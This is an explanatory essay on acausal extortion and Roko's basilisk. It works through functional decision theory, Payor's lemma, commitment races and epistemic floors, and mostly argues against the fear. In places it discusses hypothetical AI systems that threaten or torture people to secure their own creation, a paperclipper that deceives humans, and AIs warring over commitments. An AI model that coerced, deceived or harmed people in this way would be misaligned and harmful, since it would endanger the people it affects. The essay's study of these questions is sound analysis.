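These humans have some code to look at, and Alice knew Bob's code exactly. A person who worries about a future predictor can only imagine it, because nobody has written its code yet. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon writes that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as simulating it. He says he would want at least a planet-sized brain and a lot of time to think about moral philosophy before he tried to simulate an AI that might blackmail him.

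The person who recalled Soares's reply set a lower but still demanding standard. They told the questioner that someone would need to have done something like mathematics, perhaps starting from a particular AI design and working out how well they could model the AI's model of them. Neither standard comes with a derivation, and agents can sometimes coordinate while knowing much less about each other.

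### Twins and rocks

The twins in the prisoner's dilemma know only that they think alike, yet functional decision theory tells both of them to cooperate. They don't have to be very alike. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m*. An agent who treats her choice as evidence expects *m* × $1,000,000 from cooperating. If she defects, she gets $1,000 when the choices match and $1,001,000 when they don't. Cooperating has the higher expected value when *m* is more than 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

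Identical twins also pass the test. One of them can't become a defector while the other stays the same, because both decide by the same reasoning.

Soares agrees that a rough prediction can be enough, but he requires one side's action to be "at least minimally sensitive" to the other's. He imagines a variant of Newcomb's predictor, Omicron, who puts the $1,000,000 in the box whatever the agent does. An agent who follows functional decision theory takes both of Omicron's boxes. She would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move can't depend on hers.

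A person who would help every AI they imagined threatening them, or refuse every one, is in the rock's position.

Soares allows one exception: someone should cooperate with the rock if most of the agents she expects to meet would cooperate only with those who had done so. By the same reasoning, a predictor might carry out a threat against someone who couldn't tell it from a bluff, if enough powerful agents would treat the predictor better for doing so. Soares doubts that many agents would object to a paperclipper cheating humans who had simply trusted it. They would seem to have even less reason to reward a predictor for torturing someone.

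A person and a predictor are also less alike than the twins, who face the same decision with the same payoffs. The person is deciding whether to help, while the predictor is deciding whether to spend resources on punishment. Their choices would be linked as the twins' are only if the person's reasoning about whether the predictor would punish matched the predictor's own. If the predictor then decided to bluff, the person would have worked out that it was bluffing.

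A commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that understanding a decision theory, even thoroughly, is different from making decisions by it. Someone who reads about the twins and then gives money to an AI project because they can't sleep is acting on fear. Reading about a decision procedure doesn't mean they share one with the predictor.

Some people think that even identical twins have no reason to cooperate. The same dispute arises over evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which extends the twins' reasoning to a very large universe. A person's decision to cooperate is supposed to be evidence that many distant agents who think in the same way have cooperated too. A critic who defends causal decision theory in the comments on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* argues that thought experiments almost never provide evidence, and that a theory isn't obviously defective just because some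 people find one of its recommendations intuitively wrong. If causal decision theory is right, this kind of correlation gives the threatened person no reason to help and the predictor no reason to punish.

### Cooperating with a paperclip maximiser

The questioner also appealed to Yudkowsky himself, who had apparently suggested that it would be rational to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with a paperclip maximiser from another universe. The questioner asked why a lack of detailed knowledge should rule out blackmail if it didn't rule out cooperation in that case.

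The suggestion may have been weaker than this. As the questioner remembered it, Yudkowsky's comment was "I didn't say you should defect", which is not quite advice to cooperate. He could also have meant that cooperation makes sense when the human and the paperclip maximiser can predict each other well enough, which would not settle how much the human must know.

There was a similar argument in the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Wei Dai, a programmer who devised a decision theory closely related to Yudkowsky's, thought that Yudkowsky had once encouraged the confusion Soares was trying to clear up. About 15 years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would cooperate even when they could defect unseen, because less smart players would predict how smart players behave. Dai took this to mean that a human should be able to coordinate with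 a superintelligence. This seemed to imply that people could build an AI that didn't share their values and expect it to treat them well in return.

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been thinking of players as limited as humans. The less smart players he had in mind could still simulate the others faithfully, except for certain random numbers they couldn't compute. Dai pointed out that the old discussion had been about a game between a smart player and Dai himself, so it was natural to assume that humans were included.

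In the old comment, Yudkowsky warned Dai that he would lose out if he misjudged how these agents reason, because they would calculate that his action didn't really depend on theirs. The same applies to a frightened person with a mistaken idea of the predictor. Even Yudkowsky's early view, which Dai considered too optimistic, doesn't support the idea that a rough guess about a superintelligence is enough to make it keep a bargain or carry out a threat.

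Another commenter applied this to building AI. Humanity's decision to build a superintelligence doesn't now depend on whether the superintelligence would repay it, so the commenter saw no reason to expect repayment. Making the decision depend on repayment would require people to predict the behaviour of AIs that don't exist yet, which might be harder than giving those AIs human values. Dai objected to part of this reasoning, because players in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to choose without seeing each other's moves. Yudkowsky had suggested that they could still respond to each other through simulation or logical inference. But Dai thought Yudkowsky had overestimated how well humans could do this, so Dai wasn't claiming that they could do it now.

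### Could a short argument be enough?

In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a post that LessWrong's users voted down, the questioner tried to explain why detailed knowledge might be unnecessary. Most of a superintelligence's mind would have nothing to do with whether to punish a particular human. That decision might rest on a short argument, roughly that more people will help to create an AI if they expect it to punish those who don't. A human can follow all of this argument. If the predictor follows it too, the two may be like the twins after all, at least on this subject.

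This is right about how much knowledge is needed. You can predict whether a friend will come to dinner without knowing how the friend's liver works. The threatened person only has to predict one decision correctly, for reasons connected with how the predictor will actually make it.

But the short argument leaves out most of what the predictor would consider. Whether punishment is worthwhile depends on what the predictor would give up to carry it out, how valuable the help was and whether this person's choice depended on the threat. The person doesn't know these things, and the predictor can find out much more about them. So the person can understand the argument and still not know whether the predictor would punish them.

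The questioner also considered whether the predictor could cheat by running the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind, concluding that it should punish people, and then ignoring that conclusion. The questioner thought this would undermine itself, because a human could foresee it only by understanding that the sealed-off reasoning didn't affect the predictor's behaviour. The questioner added that under a theory like functional decision theory, if the predictor can discard the argument, the human must have been mistaken to accept it.

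That last point is correct, but it supports Yudkowsky. A bluff succeeds when the victim is mistaken. Someone who has accepted the short argument will help both a predictor that believes it and one that ignores it, so they fail the test. Someone who suspects that the predictor will ignore the argument might refuse, but they would refuse both predictors unless they could tell which one they faced.

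Another worried LessWrong user tried to avoid the problem by imagining a simpler threatener, an alien of ordinary intelligence that controls an obedient superintelligence and uses it to torture simulations of people. A human could imagine such an alien's thoughts much more easily than a superintelligence's. One reply was that people know nothing about aliens and find even other humans hard to predict. An alien that bluffs is also as easy to imagine as one that doesn't, so imagining the alien in detail doesn't help someone who has no evidence about which kind is really there.

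### What if punishment raises compliance only slightly?

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* didn't understand why strong knowledge was necessary. They suggested that an AI might expect torture to make people slightly more likely to cooperate, and that this could be worth the resources if it made the AI more likely to exist. They asked someone to explain the mistake in this reasoning.

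The arithmetic is sound. By the break-even rule, even a very small probability of dependence can make punishment worthwhile if the predictor loses little by punishing compared with what it gains from the help. A person who is only slightly able to tell a real threat from a bluff could therefore still give the predictor a slight reason to mean it, although Yudkowsky's talk of strong knowledge makes the requirement sound all or nothing.

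The commenter's question leaves out the help that a bluff would have produced anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 would help an AI that nobody feared, and that fear of punishment raises the number to 11. If people would be just as afraid of a bluffer, the predictor gets the ten extra helpers without punishing anyone. Being willing to follow through benefits it only if this brings in a twelfth helper, and it would then have to punish the other 988 people. Following through would be worthwhile if the predictor's loss from punishing one person were less than about a thousandth of its gain from one person's help.

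It isn't obvious where the twelfth helper would come from, because nobody alive today can see what a future predictor does to those who refused. The twelfth helper would need evidence, available today, that would be different if the predictor were going to bluff.

Soares accepts that humans have some ability to tell friendly AIs from hostile ones, but he thinks this is irrelevant. A particular paperclipper cares whether the humans could tell from its own code what it would do, and whether they decided accordingly. Sorting AIs into types somewhat better than chance doesn't show that humans can predict a particular AI from its code.

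For example, someone might start to help because they noticed that companies were building unusually vengeful AIs. Their choice would depend on the companies' behaviour. But a predictor descended from those AIs could share their reputation and still decide to bluff, and the person would have seen the same evidence either way. The exception would be an AI whose design forced it to carry out every threat, which would punish people whether or not it gained anything.

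None of this proves that the slight increase is exactly zero. If punishment takes few enough resources, the answer depends on whether the predictor can become as sure as Soares thinks that a particular person's evidence had no connection with its decision.

### Critch's short proofs

Stories about acausal bargains usually rely on simulations. One civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that this would be a wasteful way to reach an agreement. Each civilisation could instead write an argument or a formal proof about the other, and a proof can be short even when it is about an agent who is also reasoning about proofs. This could worry someone who had taken comfort in a superintelligence's mind being too large for a human to simulate, because a human might still be able to follow a short proof about it.

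Critch's simplest example is Payor's lemma, a theorem in the logic of what can be proved. Let *x* be the statement that two agents both cooperate. Each agent follows a rule, which is to cooperate if there is a proof that "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The rule sounds circular, but it leads to cooperation in six steps:

1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" is also true, because its second half is true.
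2. Anyone who had a proof of *x* could therefore turn it into a proof of that "if" statement.
3. Because of the rule that both agents follow, a proof of the "if" statement would make them cooperate, and *x* would be true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. This is the "if" statement itself.
5. The first four steps are a proof of the "if" statement, so such a proof exists.
6. By the rule in step 3, both agents cooperate.

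The assumption in step 3 is □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, where □ means "it is provable that". The lemma is that anyone who can prove this assumption can also prove *x*.

Neither agent has to run a copy of the other. Each needs to know only that the other follows the rule. Critch's method could therefore greatly reduce the computing and knowledge an agreement requires, and Raemon's planet-sized brain may be unnecessary.

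But the agents still have to know that the rule is true of them. For a threat, the person would need a similar proof about how the predictor responds to people who refuse. Such a proof would pass the test, because no sound proof could show that a bluffing predictor would punish anyone, and a person who would help only on the strength of a proof would therefore refuse. Nobody has such a proof, because nobody has a description of the predictor from which to derive one. A person who assumes that the predictor follows the rule can complete the remaining steps without an error, but they could write the same steps if the predictor was bluffing, so the steps don't show what the real predictor would do.

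It is also uncertain whether superintelligences would reason this way. One commenter on Critch's essay objected that searching for proofs can take an impractical amount of computing, and that nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Raemon had heard people argue that superintelligences would use neither proofs nor simulations, but some other kind of model or a mixture of methods. Another commenter wondered how much Critch's proposal differed from ECL, which doesn't need simulations either.

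Critch meant his essay to be reassuring. He had proved theorems about when acausal trade is possible, and he believed that the idea holds no powerful danger for anyone who thinks about it clearly. His main candidate for a norm that distant civilisations would share is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. A civilisation that respected boundaries would get another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself. Critch also suggests that people consider whether they want such norms to influence them, so that they don't feel compelled to accept them.

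A norm of this kind might discourage extortion without the threatened person having to understand any particular predictor. But Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, just as humans don't always treat one another well. The commenter who doubted the proofs also questioned whether the norms would cover humans, since other civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough, or might hold humanity's treatment of animals against it.

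### When both sides are AIs

The usual argument against detailed extortion of humans depends on how little a human can find out about a superintelligence. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* worried about threats between advanced AIs, whether or not they shared human values, because this argument would no longer apply.

Soares's password story shows how that could happen. The same paperclipper that cheats the humans deals honestly with the alien superintelligence, which can read its whole mind. An AI that could inspect another AI so thoroughly might give in to a real threat and ignore a bluff. Because it could tell the two apart, as humans can't, the other AI could then have a reason to mean its threats. If the threatened AI cared about people, the other AI might threaten to harm them.

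The commenter thought that fully understanding the problem would require answering philosophical questions that humans probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. This was one reason the commenter wanted AIs to improve at philosophy as they improve at other things. They could then correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to users and repeating those mistakes.

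The worry is about threats between AIs, and it doesn't make things worse for a person frightened by a threat today. However well a future superintelligence can read minds, nothing discovered later can make that person's choice depend on something they couldn't detect when they made it. If they let an advanced AI decide whether to comply, though, the choice could depend on what that AI could prove about the predictor.

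## Does a more accurate predictor make refusing safer?

If a predictor punishes only when it has something to gain, greater accuracy makes it less dangerous to someone who would refuse whatever it did, because that person is in danger only if the predictor misjudges them. Yet people who fear a future superintelligence tend to fear it more the better they think it could model them.

Suppose at first that the predictor never misjudges anyone. It faces the same three kinds of people as in the earlier model: firm refusers, unconditional helpers, and conditional helpers, who help only if the punishment is real.

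| Person | What the predictor gains by meaning its threat | What a perfect predictor does |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refuser | Nothing, because they refuse anyway | Bluffs, and doesn't punish them |
| Unconditional helper | Nothing, because they would also help a bluffer | Bluffs, and gets their help |
| Conditional helper | Their help | Means the threat and gets their help, so it never has to punish them |

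A perfect predictor that cares only about results therefore punishes nobody. Both kinds of helper still lose whatever they give.

By the time the predictor exists, a person has either helped or not, so it has to work out what they would have done if it had been a different kind of predictor. That is harder to check than a forecast. Newcomb's predictor can have a record of being right 99% of the time, but nobody can look up what a person would have done in circumstances that never arose. The predictor could simulate the person in both circumstances, but its answer would only be as good as the simulation.

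### When the predictor makes mistakes

A firm refuser is in danger if the predictor takes them for a conditional helper. It then means its threat, the person refuses as they always would have, and it punishes them. The opposite mistake hurts only the predictor, which bluffs to a conditional helper and loses their help. So if the predictor punishes only to get results, a firm refuser's risk is at most the rate at which it mistakes firm refusers for conditional helpers. The risk is lower still if the predictor may never exist. (This leaves aside the person's own doubt about whether the whole analysis is right.)

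The predictor can make this mistake without believing that the person is a conditional helper. In the earlier example with invented figures, punishing one person took so little computing that it was worthwhile if the probability of dependence was above about 5 in 10^24. That predictor would punish any refuser unless it was almost certain that the person wasn't a conditional helper. To lower the probability from Soares's figure of one in a million to below one in 10^24, it would need evidence as strong as correctly calling about 60 coin flips.

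Computing power alone won't supply the evidence needed to tell a firm refuser from a conditional helper. A superintelligence might have a scan of someone's brain, or just a few hundred forum posts. A faster computer can draw better conclusions from those records, but it can't recover a fact that no record preserves. If the surviving records fit both kinds of person equally well, the predictor's initial estimate doesn't change.

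Chance in the person's choice also limits prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model, or a person whose choices are partly random, weakens the link between the prediction and the choice without ending it. Two calculators working on the same sum will almost always agree, even though a cosmic ray might change a digit in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an old story in which Death tells someone in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. Death predicts people perfectly, so if they flee to Aleppo, he will be waiting there. But someone who chooses the city by tossing a truly random coin has a 50% chance of escaping him.

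If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to help a future AI, the predictor can't foresee the result, but it can still know that the person's choice won't depend on whether it is bluffing. Chance makes a dangerous mistake more likely only if it affects how the person decides. For example, someone might usually ignore the threat but, on one sleepless night in 1,000, try to work out what the predictor would really do.

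Finally, the predictor might judge people in groups. The questioner in the LessWrong thread suggested that a superintelligence might treat most people who had thought about the basilisk as equivalent. If a group contained 999 firm refusers and one conditional helper, a predictor that had to treat them all alike might decide to make a genuine threat in order to persuade the helper. It would then punish the 999 refusers even though it knew the threat could not persuade them.

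An accurate predictor would normally have no reason to treat refusers and conditional helpers alike, since it could exempt the refusers and save the resources. Human courts can't do this, because a court that pardoned every thief whom no sentence could have deterred would soon hear that excuse from every thief. A predictor that could check the excuse could accept it only when it was true. But if the conditional helper responded only to how the predictor treated refusers in general, better prediction of individuals wouldn't protect any of the refusers.

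### Why better evidence doesn't lower every estimate

Even if a capable predictor studies everybody, it can't expect beforehand that the probability of dependence will fall for everybody. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why with the example of Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee wrote that the accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches try to seem virtuous. But if a good life is evidence that a woman is a witch, a wicked life has to be evidence that she isn't.

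The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let *H* be the claim that a person is a conditional helper, and let *E* be something the predictor might discover about them. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

The starting probability is a weighted average of the two probabilities the predictor could end up with, so if one is below it, the other must be above it. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) treats this as a basic rule of reasoning. Thinking about results that haven't come in yet provides no new information, so it shouldn't change anyone's probabilities.

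Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor has a test that gives the wrong answer about one person in a million, whichever kind of person they are. One person in a million is a conditional helper. If it tested a trillion people, it could expect these results:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional helpers | 999,999 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 999,999 | 999,998,000,001 |

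About two people in a million test positive. Half of them are conditional helpers, so the predictor's estimate for each rises from one in a million to one in two. For everyone else, the estimate falls to about one in a trillion. The average over all trillion people is still one in a million.

If punishment is worthwhile when the chance that someone will give in is 5 in 10^24, an estimate of one in a trillion is too high to protect anybody. The predictor would have to run more tests. If their errors are independent, three negative results lower the estimate to about one in 10^24, and the predictor should bluff. But a firm refuser has about three chances in a million of getting at least one false positive. One false positive would leave the estimate at one in a trillion, and the predictor would mean its threat.

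With five tests, a single false positive no longer matters, because the four negative results outweigh it. The refuser would need to get two false positives, which has a probability of about one in 100 billion. So better prediction does make refusing safer, in this example by a factor of 300,000, but one in 100 billion is still 10 trillion times larger than one in 10^24. The predictor can be as sure as Soares says about nearly every firm refuser it studies, even if a firm refuser's risk of being one of the exceptions is much larger than one in 10^24.

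The independence of the errors is a big assumption. If all five tests relied on the same damaged brain scan, they might all fail together, and the extra tests would add very little. A predictor that understood this would keep its estimate near one in a trillion, and in this example its threat to everyone would then be sincere.

The same tests also make the predictor increasingly certain about the conditional helpers, so its capability drives the probability of dependence towards zero only for people whose choices don't depend on it.

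This makes the predictor's ability less comforting to someone who isn't sure which kind of person they are. In *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics journal article, Anne and Bob start with different estimates of the same thing. Under standard conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's estimate closer to her starting estimate. One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results would reproduce the other's.

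Suppose Anne is the threatened person and Bob is the predictor, who starts with an estimate of one in a million that she is a conditional helper. If Anne is certain that she is a firm refuser, she expects the single test to lower his estimate, but only by half on average, to one in two million, because a rare false positive raises it so much. If she instead thinks there is a 1% chance that she is a conditional helper, she should expect the test to raise his estimate to about one in 200 on average. Bob's skill therefore reassures her only if she was already more confident than he was that she is a firm refuser.

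Conservation of expected evidence applies to a fixed claim, such as the claim that a person would have helped only if the punishment was real. But the influence that one agent seems to have over another can shrink predictably. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes an example with agents who follow evidential decision theory. Three people in a circle can each pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, they usually learn whether that person has paid. Each then has little reason to treat her own choice as evidence about the person on her right, because she already knows what that person did.

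A predictor that knows someone refused is in a similar position. If it follows evidential decision theory and takes the refusal into account, its decision to punish should give it very little evidence about a choice it already knows, however accurately it models the person. Finnveden leaves out agents who predict one another, so this is only an analogy. The argument also wouldn't protect anyone from a predictor that had adopted a policy of punishing refusers before it learned what they chose.

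### Refusing as a policy

If firm refusal is easy to recognise, the predictor can't often mistake a firm refuser for someone who would give in, so it may help to settle on refusing in advance. Functional decision theory handles blackmail this way. Fiona, the agent who received the letter demanding $1,000, refuses because people who refuse get fewer such letters.

Suppose the stranger who demanded $10 from the homeowner can predict how homeowners will respond and is right 999 times in 1,000. He threatens those he expects to pay and leaves the others alone. Refusing is then the better policy. A homeowner who always pays will almost certainly be threatened, and loses $9.99 on average. One who always refuses is threatened only if the stranger makes a mistake, and with $5,000 of damage at stake, she loses $5 on average.

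If the threatened damage is $50,000, the refuser loses $50 on average and paying becomes the better policy. But if the stranger's predictions also improve and he is wrong only once in 10,000 times, her average loss falls back to $5. Refusing is better whenever the error rate multiplied by the threatened damage is less than about $10, the amount the stranger demands. Each tenfold drop in the error rate therefore makes refusing the better policy against threats ten times as large.

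A case with a different letter, which Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, shows why evidential decision theory has trouble here. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It writes to her only in two cases: there are no termites and she will pay it $1,000 when she gets the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

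If she would pay, she gets the letter only when the house is sound. She pays under the evidential theory because paying is proof that she has no termites. But paying has no effect on the termites, so a woman who would refuse has them just as often and saves $1,000 whenever the house is sound. She refuses under both the causal and the functional theories.

A frightened person can make the same mistake without receiving a letter. They might give money to an AI project because people who give seem less likely to be punished, and feel relieved to be one of them. If the predictor would have been bluffing either way, the payment bought them reassurance but didn't change whether they would be punished.

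### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he also thinks the theory is wrong. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but he replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you already face the threat.

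The homeowner's average loss is $5 because the stranger leaves her alone on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and does $5,000 of damage on the other one. Schwarz would ask why those 999 occasions should matter to her once the stranger is at the door and she can either pay $10 or lose $5,000.

In the comments, a defender of functional decision theory replied that if the blackmailer were infallible, a person who follows the theory could never be in this position. If he were only very good at predicting, they would rarely be in it and would still come out ahead overall. Schwarz said he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He agreed that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average than selfish people who follow causal decision theory. But he preferred to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about, and he thought the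 causal theory usually wins on that test. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one, and that neither side could prove its verdict on the $1 from neutral premises.

He also gives a case where reasoning about policies leads to a very odd conclusion. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist, so under the theory he should have the child.

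To work out what refusing would lead to, someone who follows the theory has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't actually give. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to assign probabilities under that supposition. The claim that a refuser would never have received the threat depends on such an account, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares make it. The comparison of average losses in the homeowner example doesn't, because it is only about how often two kinds of people face the threat.

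Schwarz's case also differs from that of someone worried about a future predictor. His victim knows that the blackmailer has already made a mistake and that refusing means certain ruin. Nobody alive today knows that a predictor will take them for a conditional helper, so someone worried about one is more like a homeowner who has heard that such strangers exist. Even a causal decision theorist in that position could refuse, because any punishment would come after the refusal and she could weigh its probability like that of any other consequence.

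A predictor that agreed with Schwarz would see no point in punishing anyone, because punishment can't undo a refusal. So a person who rejects functional decision theory because of his arguments loses one reason for refusing, but also much of the reason to expect a threat.

Schwarz's own account of how to resist blackmail leads to an exception when the predictor is vengeful. He says that an agent can follow causal decision theory and still refuse to pay if it has enough pride to prefer bringing the blackmailer down. Blackmailers would tend to avoid such an agent. A person who hates giving in to bullies could become a firm refuser in this way without any view about decision theory. But a vengeful predictor could have the same kind of reason to punish, and might do so even if it knew that the person would never have helped.

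### Who commits first?

The table of three kinds of people assumes that the predictor looks at a person before deciding whether to mean its threat. It might instead decide first, in which case its accuracy would not protect a firm refuser.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

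Kokotajlo says that who commits first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, and that clock time is only a helpful metaphor for this. A person alive today may therefore not commit first, even though the predictor doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks about the predictor's threat before deciding how to respond is, in this sense, choosing second. The questioner feared that this had happened to them and that the basilisk had committed first.

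Firm refusal can also fail when both sides commit. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war. Similarly, if a person had committed to refusing and a predictor had committed to punishing refusers, both would get their worst outcome.

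*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) questions whether a smart enough predictor would notice a person's firmness and give up. A firm refuser deliberately ignores what the predictor has committed to, because paying attention to it would make them easier to exploit. The predictor can ignore the refuser's commitment for the same reason. Some researchers hope that updateless agents, which follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned anything about their situation, could avoid bad commitments. But two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are still playing Chicken, and each may refuse to yield because it expects the other to yield.

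Researchers haven't found an easy solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. A few days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. That left a more modest hope that a slight clash between two sides' commitments needn't lead to disaster.

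These arguments are more worrying for two AIs than for a person and a future predictor. In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works because the other driver sees it happen. A predictor that commits to punishing people who refused in the past can't show them the commitment. Kokotajlo says bluffing is impossible in the cases he has in mind because others are watching each agent's thoughts, but no human can watch a superintelligence's thoughts in that way.

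So a predictor that thought it through would see that committing to punish refusers gained it almost nothing from humans, but it might commit before thinking it through. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit first to push agents into committing before they have thought enough, though he isn't certain that these "commitment races" are a big problem. A commitment meant for rival AIs could be broad enough to include people. A predictor bound by such a commitment could punish a firm refuser even if it knew with complete certainty that they would never have helped.

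### Can a frightened person refuse?

In the LessWrong thread, someone told the questioner that people choose whether acausal extortion works. They can act on the threat, which creates an incentive to make it, or they can refuse. The questioner asked whether a person can always refuse, and later wrote that they might have to give in if the punishment were terrible enough.

Deciding to refuse is easy, but someone who has decided may still give in after a month of sleeping badly. Kokotajlo describes resolving, when he first learned about updateless agents, to be one from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything at the time. A friend of his, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he points out how badly that could have gone if she had been able to bind herself. Because humans mostly can't bind themselves, their threats are less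 dangerous, but they are also less reliable at refusing.

But someone whose resolve fails isn't necessarily a conditional helper. Suppose a woman resolves to ignore the threat, lies awake worrying about it, and gives money to an AI project in the morning. She would have given the money even if the predictor had been bluffing, and if she had slept well, she would have refused in either case. A perfect predictor would therefore have no more reason to mean its threat to her than to someone who never wavered.

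An imperfect predictor might find her harder to classify, so her risk could be somewhat higher than a firm refuser's. She has also lost whatever she gave away. But she can be in the safer group without a strong will, as long as she can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and being frightened doesn't help her do that.

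## Can anyone justify a probability below one in 10^24?

Soares was describing the probability a superintelligence might assign after using a star's worth of resources to study how humans think. A frightened person has only a handful of arguments, most from internet forums, and has to decide how far to trust them. Critics of very small probabilities think this rules out one in 10^24 as a human credence, because the chance of a mistake in the arguments is so much larger. They propose an epistemic floor, a level below which nobody can justify a credence in a claim of this kind.

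### The chance that the argument is wrong

The same worry came up over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no probability for this, but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of less than one in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper objects that the chance that this figure is wrong is far greater than one in 10^40.

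In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. But the theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or the expert could make an arithmetic mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, they consider the estimate suspect.

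The rule of total probability shows how much this matters. Let *H* be the harm and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*H* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose someone has an argument that a predictor will never punish them, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. Even if a sound argument would make the harm impossible, they still have to count the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. For the total probability of harm to be below one in 10^24, that conditional probability has to be below one in 10^22. The argument can't justify such a low number, because the number applies only if the argument is flawed. The person therefore needs another reason for a probability nearly as small as the one they were trying to justify.

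Greater confidence in the argument makes this easier, but not by much. If the chance of a flaw is one in a million, the probability of the harm given a flaw still has to be below one in 10^18. If the chance of a flaw is one in a trillion, that probability has to be below one in a trillion.

Arguments about how a superintelligence would treat threats don't deserve enough confidence to justify a probability below one in 10^24. Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is wrong. People also make mistakes with the numbers, as Soares did with his coin tosses and Bostrom with his total for simulating human history. Neither mistake weakens the argument much, but people who write carefully about these subjects make errors far more often than once in 10^24 attempts.

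Another way to test a credence is to ask how often the person would be wrong about other claims they consider equally unlikely. If someone is right to use one in 10^24, they could dismiss 10^24 such claims and expect to be wrong about once. At one claim per second, that would take more than two million times the present age of the universe. So nobody can have a track record that supports such a number, and it has to come from a theory they have good reason to trust.

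If a person had 12 arguments against acausal extortion, each with a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all 12 failed would be one in 10^24. But the actual arguments are not independent. Most assume that the predictor cares only about results, and most rely on human ideas about how a much more intelligent mind would make decisions, so one false assumption could defeat several arguments together.

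However, a flaw in the argument doesn't automatically lead to the harm. Suppose Soares's reasoning fails because causal decision theory is correct. A predictor that followed that theory would have no reason to punish past refusals either, so the person would still be safe. Similarly, a mistake in Mangano's reasoning wouldn't create a black hole. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his argument had one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that a flawed argument left one chance in a million of disaster. The total would be one in a billion, which is 10^31 times higher than the figure he gave but a million times lower than the chance of a flaw.

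### What a deck of cards shows

People can sometimes justify probabilities far below one in 10^24. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. If you write down one of them at random and then someone shuffles the deck fairly, the chance that the cards will match your list is about one in 8 × 10^67. Doubts about the shuffle hardly affect this, because there is no reason why a dealer's clumsiness or dishonesty should produce the order you wrote down.

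A new deck comes in the manufacturer's order. If there is a one in a million chance that the dealer only pretended to shuffle it, you should assign a probability of about one in a million to the cards still being in that order. That is roughly 10^62 times the probability under a fair shuffle. The manufacturer's order and the order on your list are each one of 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but a fake shuffle would make the manufacturer's order almost certain, and nothing in particular would make the order on your list likely.

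So doubt about an argument keeps a credence high only if the claim is reasonably likely in some cases where the argument fails. People who disagree about the punishment threat disagree partly about which prediction it resembles. The questioner in the LessWrong thread had a simple story in which punishment was likely, because a superintelligence would want to exist and threatening people would help. Someone who thinks this is one of countless arbitrary stories about future minds would see the threat as more like the order on the piece of paper.

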